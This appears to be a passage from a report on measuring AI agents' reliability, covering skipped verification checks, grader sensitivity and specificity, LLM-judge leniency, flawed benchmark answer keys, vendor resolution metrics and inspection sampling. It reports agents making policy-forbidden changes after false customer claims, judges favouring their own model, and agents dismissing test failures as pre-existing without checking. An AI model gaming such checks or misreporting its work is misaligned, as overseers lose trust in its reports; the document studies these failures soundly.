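Some rules cover more than the final database, though. An identity check protects a customer's private information during the conversation, and an auditor may need evidence that an employee or agent followed a procedure. In such cases, the check is required even if the final database is correct.

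Whether most other checks are worth making depends on how often the unchecked condition is false. Suppose an agent takes the customer's word about the booking date in 12% of cancellations, and 3% of customers have the date wrong. In 10,000 cancellations, it will take the customer's word 1,200 times and wrongly cancel about 36 reservations. If each wrong cancellation costs the airline $300, the average loss per skipped check is $9, far more than a database lookup costs. If only one customer in 100,000 had the date wrong, the average loss would be less than a cent.

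Rerunning a test with an honest customer wouldn't reveal this problem, because the date is correct in every trial. Rerunning a test with an invoice that matches its purchase order also wouldn't expose an agent that never checks purchase orders. But if 2% of new invoices don't match, that agent has an 87% chance of accepting at least one bad invoice in the next hundred.

The estimate of 36 also assumes that agents are no more likely to skip the check when the customer is wrong. They may be more likely to, because a confident claim can lead an agent to skip it. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a patient who books a clinic appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Almost every agent accepted this without looking up the membership. A patient who wanted the discount but wasn't entitled to it would make the same claim.

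PolicyGuide tested this kind of manipulation on 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers made false claims to get changes that the policy forbids. GPT 5.4 made the forbidden change in 20.0% of trials alone and in 8.7% with PolicyGuide guiding it.

PolicyGuard, a third system, reviews each data-changing call just before it happens. It reduced successful manipulation to 12.5%, but on ordinary airline tasks, 32.5% of its data-changing calls lacked a required lookup, compared with 25.4% for GPT 5.4 alone. Rabinovich and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how often a model broke the policy outright and how often it had a latent failure. Counting skipped checks is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent on cases where the check would have changed the answer, such as when a customer who booked three days ago claims to have booked this morning.

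## Error rates of the graders

People can check a sample of the artefacts by hand, measure how often the automatic grader is wrong, and use that error rate to correct the reported success rate.

Sensitivity is the share of good artefacts that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad artefacts that it fails. False fails lower sensitivity and false passes lower specificity. The reported rate is made up of good artefacts that the grader rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

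reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' work. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 98% passes 900 of 1,000 invoice entries. The number that are really correct depends heavily on its specificity:

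| | Specificity 60% | Specificity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries that it passes | 845 | 700 |
| Faulty entries that it passes | 55 | 200 |
| Reported rate | 90% | 90% |
| True rate | 86% | 71% |

A grader's errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the reported success rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. An agent that is right 98% of the time would have a reported rate of 89%.

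If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader passes good and bad artefacts equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking Youden's J before trusting any corrected rate.

### Specificity is lower for near misses

A grader's measured specificity depends on which bad artefacts the tester used. The script that does not check the expense account would fail every blank form, so its measured specificity would be 100% in a test on blank forms, even though it would pass every invoice with printer cartridges in the wrong account.

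*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language-model judges notice that an agent's run has failed. The agent spends a simulated working day as an employee, with other language models playing its colleagues. Each of the 100 tasks has a list of checks, and a run passes only if it meets them all. Five models read 446 finished runs, without seeing the checks, and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. They rejected runs that had failed four or more checks 82% of the time, but rejected runs that had failed only one check 32% of the time. Most failed runs had failed only one.

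If the reported success rate is 90% and the grader's sensitivity is 98%, the true rate is 90% when the grader's specificity is 82%, but 73% when its specificity is 32%. A tester who calibrated the grader on gross failures would find the higher specificity and conclude that the reported rate needed no correction.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of good artefacts changes, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether an artefact is correct. Near misses break that condition because the verdict then also depends on how wrong the artefact is. For example, two agents might both succeed on 80% of jobs, but the grader catches 82% of the older agent's gross failures and only 32% of the newer agent's near misses. The newer agent's reported success rate is then 92%, ten points above the older agent's 82%, although their true rates are equal. Correcting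 the 92% with the specificity measured on the older agent gives 92.5%, still well above the true 80%.

Fiedler found large differences of this kind between two small models answering biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using a single calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. An office that replaces its agent should therefore measure the grader's error rates again on the new agent's work.

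### How much a small human-checked sample can tell

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity come from artefacts that people have also judged, and any error in them carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate squared standard error as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m_bad + θ² × se(1 − se)/m_good] / J²

where r is the reported rate over n artefacts, θ is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m_good and m_bad are the numbers of good and bad artefacts in the human-checked sample. Dividing by J² greatly increases the uncertainty when the grader is poor.

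Suppose the office has the grader's verdicts on 1,000 entries, and people check another 100 chosen at random. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of each way to estimate the success rate.

| Method | Specificity 60% | Specificity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correction formula | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| The 100 human verdicts alone | 3.5 | 4.5 |
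| Human and grader verdicts combined | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The uncorrected rate is off by 4 points in one case and 19 in the other, although it looks precise. With a specificity of 30%, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 71% runs from about 51% to 92%, which includes the uncorrected rate of 90%.

In both cases the office would do better to ignore the grader and count the human verdicts. The correction formula is more useful when the grader is good. If the grader's specificity were 95%, the formula's standard error would be about 2 points. Lee and colleagues also suggest checking a small pilot sample, then deciding whether to check more good or more bad artefacts. In the 60% case, a random sample of 100 contains only about 14 faulty entries, so specificity is the less certain of the two estimates.

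The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on the 1,000 − grader's pass rate on the 100)

The weight λ is larger for a more accurate grader and zero for a useless one. In Fiedler's simulations, this method degraded much less than the correction formula as J fell, but it requires human verdicts on each agent's own work.

### What language-model judges let through

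*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several graders on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, some of which require the agent to refuse a request. Two people judged 120 trials. They found 55 that were fully correct and 11 in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct trials failed, of 55 |
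|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Comparison with the benchmark's answer key | 0 | 9 |
| Check for an unexpected or missing change | 0 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, passed nearly every trial. Im's estimates for all 2,160 trials in the study, from a version of this judge that read shortened transcripts, imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 8%. J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is therefore about 0.05, too low for any useful correction. When this judge graded the same trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so running it again and taking a majority vote wouldn't help.

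Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document made it stricter but not more accurate. It caught every forbidden change and 51 of the 53 trials in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing data, up from 34 of the 53. But it passed only 27% of the fully correct trials, down from 80%. Across the fully correct trials and those 53, J fell from 0.44 to 0.24. The exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work, because Im chose the 120 trials partly by how much the graders disagreed.

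The check in the last row uses no language model. It tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. It takes little compute and did well on forbidden changes, but it missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. It would also pass both near misses in the invoice example, since each invoice has an entry.

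The human verdicts are uncertain too. Two people, one of them Im, judged whether the agent had followed the policy in each trial. They agreed on only 65% of the trials at first, and on 74% after clarifying their criteria.

CoworkerBench (Barres et al.) also examined the reasons judges gave for passing faulty runs. Of these reasons, 47% never mentioned the failed check, 14% named the problem but excused it, and 39% described what the agent had done wrong and approved of it. In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. The best agent made an offer without that agreement on two of its three workdays. Five judges read each of those days three times and passed it every time, and 19 of their 30 explanations described the offer and approved of it. Telling these judges to read more carefully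 probably wouldn't have helped, since they had seen the offer and thought it was allowed.

Three of the five judges were also more lenient with their own model. The share of failed runs they caught was 24 to 33 percentage points lower for that model than for other models.

### Planting small errors

A tester can create near misses by putting one small error in each of a set of correct artefacts, then measure specificity by counting how many the grader fails. To measure sensitivity, the tester makes harmless changes instead, such as replacing "Limited" with "Ltd", and counts how many artefacts the grader passes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does both, with some edits that reverse an answer's meaning and others that change only its wording or layout. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters numbers and removes names, and also pads answers with repeated sentences to test whether a judge rewards length.

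In an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair meant to satisfy a particular grading rule and the other meant to violate it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged each answer separately. It judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 39.6%, and got both wrong in 22.7%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%, 50% and 25%. Larger judges may do much better, but this result is a reason not to choose a judge just because it is cheap.

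How often a grader misses an error also depends on the kind of error. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted faulty steps in chains of mathematical reasoning. The judge o4-mini tended to catch faults in steps with explicit fractions and equations, and to accept faults in steps written mostly as procedure. When it accepted a bad step, it often wrote that the step "directly follows" from the previous one. A judge of invoices might similarly catch a wrong total more often than a wrong expense account, so an office should plant both when testing the judge. Even then, the measured specificity may be too high, because a randomly altered number often looks odd, whereas an agent's own mistakes tend to be plausible.

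### Writing near misses into the grading rules

Barres and colleagues tried to settle borderline cases before any grading began. CoworkerBench has 566 checks, each naming one thing the agent must or must not do. On average, a check lists 5.5 examples the judge should accept and 6.3 it should reject. In the television task, the agent may tell the advertiser that tonight's programme is off and that the station will be in touch about a replacement. The agent fails the check if it names a specific time before the manager agrees, however tentative the wording.

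The researchers then tested the checks on prepared workdays. For every task, one complete and correct workday had to pass every check. They also wrote 690 faulty workdays, about seven per task, and each had to fail the checks it was written to fail. These faulty workdays cover 92.8% of the checks. For the other 7.2%, the researchers have shown only that correct work passes.

The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rules on each check and quotes its evidence, and a program confirms that the quotations exist. Human reviewers who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed with 92.9% of 1,622 rulings. Most of those rulings were passes, so the overall figure obscures the judge's higher error rate on checks that reviewers failed. Measured against a single reviewer, the judge failed 3.3% of the checks that the reviewer passed (a sensitivity of 96.7%) and passed 29.5% of those that the reviewer failed (a specificity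 of 70.5%). Two reviewers working separately agreed about 90% of the time, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be the reviewers' own.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run fails if the judge detects even one broken check. If the judge misses 29.5% of broken checks and its mistakes are independent, it will catch 70.5% of runs with one broken check, 91% of those with two and 97% of those with three. This is another reason near misses, which have only one broken check, get through.

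After discussion, two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 runs. They passed 65 runs and failed 85. The judge passed all 65 good runs and 8 of the bad ones, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. Of the runs the judge passed, 11% were failures. The reviewers had seen the judge's rulings before they reached full agreement, and those rulings may have influenced them.

The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, had a reported single-run success rate of 68.2%, or about 65% after correcting for these error rates. Barres and colleagues left their scores uncorrected because the reviewed runs came from two other models. If Astra 6.2's failures are closer to success than those of the other two models, the judge will catch fewer of them, and the true rate could be even lower.

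### The agent as its own grader

Coding agents often write and run tests before declaring a job finished. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable those tests are. Ten agents built 73 software features over a total of 263 stages, each adding to the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour at each stage, but the agents never saw the results.

The agent finished 73.8% of stages with its own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. If a stage counts as approved only when the agent's last tests passed, the agent grades its own work with a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 30% and a J of 0.07.

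One likely reason is that the agent writes its code and its tests from the same reading of the instructions. For example, an agent that takes 03/04 to mean 4 March will also write a test that expects 4 March. The researchers found 239 stages with no earlier failure in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures.

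The paper's first author checked whether the hidden tests unfairly required things that nobody had asked for, using a sample of 60 stages. For each stage, the check covered the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. The specifications stated that expectation outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the code that the agent started with. All 60 expectations therefore had some basis, although this rests on one person's judgement.

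The agents' own tests were even less reliable when the previous stage had failed. Only 24.5% of the stages that then ended with those tests passing also passed the hidden tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or said that it had existed before. It had run the same test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23.

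### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Even a grader that applies its rules perfectly will give wrong verdicts if the rules are wrong. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success. τ-bench falls short because an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of its airline tasks, since the right response to many requests is to leave the database unchanged.

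Other tasks have graders that reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its reviewers had examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently, and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). Many had tests that required one particular implementation or checked for behaviour that the task never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since models are more likely to fail tasks that reject correct work. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

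τ-bench has needed repeated repairs. Some of its answer keys told agents to break the policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy said they couldn't cancel, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, which describes a cleaned-up set of airline tasks. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses such contradictions to test whether agents can adapt to a change of policy. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, revised the benchmark, yet when Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated it into Japanese, they still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In some, a customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use, so an agent could match the answer key only by luck.

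Repairing six of the airline tasks reversed the ranking of two models. On the tasks that Yano and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% to 77.8%, while that of the much weaker gpt-oss-20b fell from 33.3% to 11.1%. Each figure is based on only 18 trials, and the repaired tasks were in Japanese while the originals were in English. The translation is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because its score on the 41 unrepaired airline tasks fell by about 10 points.

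Yano and colleagues also found an error in how τ-bench counts trials. If an agent returned an empty response or a badly formatted command, the software treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times and then dropped the trial. Under this rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3%. When the researchers counted such responses as failures, Qwen3.5-4B scored 28.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3%.

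Correcting tasks one at a time can leave the underlying policy ambiguous. A newer version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven in which *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) had found an ambiguous policy. Two of the seven depend on the same clause, but the revised answer key allows a workaround in one and forbids it in the other, because the maintainers changed the customers' instructions instead of clarifying the policy.

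Checking that the reference solution passes is a common safeguard, but it can't catch every fault. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced some errors that the program generating the answers shared with the program checking them. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger check when generating 1,000 finance tasks automatically. A second agent worked out each answer from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's answer, and a third compared the two. The system wrote the question and its scoring rules only after this comparison.

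At least 76.7% of the finished tasks had needed earlier repairs. The most common problem was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules. Some rules required a fact that the question hadn't asked for, required more precision than the sources supported, or rejected a reasonable equivalent answer. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds then examined 186 of the finished tasks. Twelve still had substantial faults, and in nine of them, the faults concerned the fairness of the scoring.

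Nine tasks out of 186 is about 5%, which hardly matters for an agent that fails half the time. But an agent that solves 98% of tasks would score only 93% if the tests for one task in twenty rejected every correct answer, and about seven in ten of its recorded failures would be test errors. The tester can find these errors only by reading the failed answers.

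## Deployed agents, their users and sampled inspection

When a company deploys an agent to handle refund requests, nobody knows the right outcome of each new request in advance. The company has to judge success by indirect signs, such as whether the customer complained or an employee had to step in. Few companies publish such figures in enough detail for outsiders to check them. The public evidence is mostly sellers' definitions of success, surveys of developers and small user studies, and it is much weaker than the evidence from benchmarks.

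### When silence counts as success

Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each "outcome". The main kind of outcome is a resolution. A customer can confirm a resolution by replying that the answer helped, but Intercom also assumes one after 24 hours without a reply to Fin's last answer. If a frustrated customer leaves without replying, Intercom therefore counts the conversation as a success and bills for it, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

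A customer's silence doesn't count as a resolution if Fin's last message was a question. Intercom also cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. That rule covers only the same conversation, so if the customer telephones instead, the original conversation would presumably still count as resolved. Someone raised this on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

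Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation can count as resolved even though the customer asked for a person. This happens when Fin is set to collect details before a handover and the customer stops replying. A conversation also counts as resolved if an employee closes it manually after Fin has answered and before Fin has escalated it.

Until May 2026, Zendesk, a competitor, generally required 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation that found the agent's reply relevant. Relevance is a weak test, since a reply about refunds can be relevant and still give the wrong amount. One type of automatic reply needed only 72 hours without a further message from the customer or a public reply from an employee. A conversation would have met that condition even if the customer was still waiting for an employee to respond.

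Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) introduced two categories of resolution. A resolution is "contained" if the agent handles the request without human involvement or follow-up, and "verified" if further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The headline rate used to count only verified resolutions and now counts both, so Zendesk warned customers that their rates might rise. It recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so the trend on its dashboard is consistent, but a rate copied into a report in April isn't comparable with one from June.

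Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, and says a separate AI model confirms each one. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handover, and a ruling by a language-model judge that the agent resolved the conversation. Such judges make the errors described in the previous section, and a seller that charges per resolution earns more when its judge is lenient. Customers are also poor graders of errors they can't see or don't mind, and someone who receives too large a refund has little reason to complain.

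Companies that automate paperwork use a related measure called the straight-through processing rate, which is the share of documents that get from arrival to final record without anyone touching them. Typically, the software gives each document a confidence score and sends those below a threshold to a clerk. Lowering the threshold raises the rate immediately but may let more mistakes through. The rate is a good measure of how much work the clerks are spared, but it is misleading about accuracy because it includes documents the agent got wrong without anyone noticing, such as an invoice booked to the wrong account.

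### One month, three rates

Suppose an online shop's agent receives 1,000 refund requests in a month. It passes 300 to employees. In another 50, it asks a question and the customer never replies. It decides the remaining 650, and an auditor later checks them all and finds 550 right decisions and 100 wrong ones. A language-model judge had approved 520 of the right decisions and 60 of the wrong ones.

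| Definition of success | Cases counted | Rate | Counted cases that were wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No employee touched the case | 700 | 70% | 150 |
| The agent answered and the customer asked for nothing more | 650 | 65% | 100 |
| A language model also judged the case resolved | 580 | 58% | 60 |

The agent correctly settled 55% of the requests by itself. The judge's figure of 58% is close to that partly because its errors offset each other, as it rejected 30 right decisions and approved 60 wrong ones. If the shop used Zendesk's categories, the judge's 580 cases would count as verified and the other 70 answered cases as contained. The change in May would then have raised the shop's headline rate from 58% to 65% without any change in the agent.

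At $0.99 per resolution, excluding any monthly fee, the 650 answered cases would cost $643.50, or $1.17 for each correct decision. Intercom also charges for a handover if the shop has set it up as the last step of a procedure. If 100 of the 300 handovers were of this kind, the shop would pay for 750 outcomes, but its resolution rate would still be 65%.

### How companies check their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 developers, 86 of whom had an agent in use or in a pilot. Of the 31 who said how they evaluated it, 74% used human checks, 52% used language-model judges and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share who used human checks at all, although the paper's abstract describes them as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. Even if the 31 were a random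 sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 57% to 86%, and these respondents were more likely to come from the researchers' own professional networks.

In the interviews, every team that used a model judge also had people check outputs. The judge scored its confidence in each output, experts reviewed the low-confidence ones, and people checked a random share of the rest. Pan and colleagues don't say how large that share was. In other teams, the agent only suggested an action and an engineer decided whether to carry it out. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own, and some learned of mistakes late. For an agent that prepares insurance requests, the first sign of an error may be a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

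LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a larger sample of 1,340 responses from late 2025, but 63% came from the technology industry, and LangChain sells tools for monitoring and evaluating agents. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way to observe what the agents did, but 22.8% didn't evaluate them. At least one in six therefore could observe their agents but didn't evaluate them. Only 44.8% evaluated live work, as opposed to testing beforehand.

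Young companies may do less evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies selling AI products, all from one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only three had structured test sets with automated scoring. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies, concludes that human review becomes harder to scale as agents produce more.

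Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) rather than survey answers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, ranging from 87% for the simplest work to 67% for the most complex. People were therefore less often involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot. In the coding agent Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching.

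These figures don't show how often anyone checked the finished output, because a person who approves a command may not read the file it produces. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic couldn't see any later review in a customer's own systems. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so the data may not apply to an accounts office.

Even when companies have people score an agent's work, reviewers differ in how strictly they score. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 scored interviews conducted by a voice and video agent. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one could therefore have hidden the whole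 improvement, and a change of reviewers did flatten the unadjusted trend. The paper is a preliminary draft about a single agent.

### How well people find an agent's mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people could supervise Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. The user can edit its plan, watch it work, take over the browser and approve important actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company gave it three tasks at once. The table shows what each person and the agent achieved together, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

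| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The recipe results would look worse under a stricter rule, because only one of the ten lists was fully correct. The researchers accepted three others as reasonable although they were incomplete, and one more because the user had noticed the error and didn't mind. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

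In a later study, 12 other employees each judged eight finished answers, four of them wrong. They saw half of the answers in Magentic-UI's ordinary display and half in a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers.

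The new display helped people reject wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they were mistaken. Among participants who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused the increase. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

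In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) studied how users fix an agent's failures on repetitive web jobs, such as searching for flights. Six people each examined recordings of three failed jobs and edited the agent's instructions. On average, they spent about 15 minutes finding the faults and 16 minutes writing guidance. With the edited instructions, the agent's success rate rose by only about five percentage points. It had often failed through small mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button to add a passenger, which the users found hard to prevent with written advice.

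Those users knew from the start that every run had failed, whereas a clerk with a stack of finished forms would first have to find the faulty ones. On the other hand, the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer agent might make fewer such mistakes or use the advice better.

Checking an agent's work earlier can make repairs faster. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on jobs that included copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. People typically confirmed an error, traced it to a step, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers modeled how long each part of this process takes and used the model to decide when the agent should pause for a check. In a test with 48 people, these pauses cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The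 saving could be large for a batch. If an agent misreads the date format on fifty invoices, a clerk who checks after the first five has five entries to fix instead of fifty.

### What a clean sample can show

An office that can't check everything can inspect a random sample. Suppose inspectors examine n items and find no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

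(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is very close to p = 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 items contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. One failure raises that limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no failures.

The rule assumes that inspectors catch every failure. If they catch only half, a true failure rate of 2% looks like 1%, so the limit after 300 apparently clean items doubles to about 2%. In general, the limit is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of items inspected and d is the share of failures that inspectors catch. If inspectors caught failures at the same rate as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, who caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the limit after 300 items would be 1.8%.

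A second inspector helps only by catching failures that the first misses. If each has an independent 50% chance of noticing each failure, together they catch 75%, and the limit falls to 1.3%. But if both believe that printer cartridges are office equipment, neither will catch that mistake, however many invoices they read.

Factories use a similar calculation, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch. A simple plan is to inspect 50 items and accept the batch if none is defective. If 2% of the items in a batch are defective, it passes with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The table compares this plan with larger samples under the same rule, assuming the batch is much larger than the sample.

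| Defects in the batch | Accepted after 50 items | Accepted after 150 items | Accepted after 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 22% |
| 1% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If inspectors catch half the defects, the 50-item plan would accept a batch with 2% defects 61% of the time. Larger samples let fewer bad batches through but also reject more batches that the office might have found acceptable. If a defect rate of 0.5% is acceptable, the 300-item plan wrongly rejects 78% of batches with that rate. The office could allow one or two defects in the sample, but it would then accept more bad batches.

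Its choice also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose batches arrive with 2% defects and clerks check and correct every item in a rejected batch. Under the 50-item plan, 36% of batches pass with their defects uncorrected, so outgoing work averages about 0.7% defects.

Even a small sample can expose a badly inflated success rate. In the refund example, the agent decided 100 of the 650 answered cases wrongly. An employee who read 50 of the 650 at random would expect to find about eight wrong decisions, if able to recognise them.

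### Random and targeted samples

Inspectors can find more errors per hour by checking the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices, of which 100 are poor scans. It gets 20 of the poor scans wrong and 9 of the other 900. Checking the 100 poor scans finds 20 errors, whereas checking 100 invoices at random finds about three.

The targeted sample can't be used to estimate the agent's overall error rate, though. Its 20% error rate is far above the true 2.9%, and assuming the remaining invoices are perfect would give 2%, which is too low. The office can get both benefits by checking all the poor scans and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the two error rates by each group's share of the invoices. If the random sample shows an error rate of 1%, the overall estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed collected the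 data needed for this estimate by sending low-confidence outputs to experts and sampling the others at random.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives an extreme example of targeted review, though the monitoring it describes is for unsafe behaviour rather than errors in office work. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. Reviewing flagged transcripts can show how many alarms are false. People would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to learn how much the monitors miss.

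### When failures share a cause

The experiments on long batches showed that agents can repeat the same error across many items. A random sample from the batch that the office wants to judge is still valid, because if 2% of the entries are wrong, the sample has the same chance of including any of them whether or not the errors share a cause.

The calculation fails when an office treats items from a few batches as independent evidence about all its batches. Suppose an agent misreads a rule in one batch out of 20 and gets all 50 invoices in it wrong, so 5% of all entries are wrong. An inspector who checks every invoice in six batches sees 300 entries. There is a 0.95^6, or 74%, chance that all 300 are correct, in which case the inspector would use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 1%.

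The inspector has made only six independent observations, not 300. Six clean batches show only that the share of bad batches is below about 39%. Checking one invoice from each of 300 batches would take the same work and almost certainly uncover the problem.

Entries made in the same period can also fail together. A model update can change how an agent handles every invoice from that day on, and Zhang and Esposito found that their agent's reliability also changed substantially between recorded updates. Three hundred clean invoices from March are therefore good evidence of the agent's reliability in March, but an office that wants to rely on it in August needs to keep sampling.
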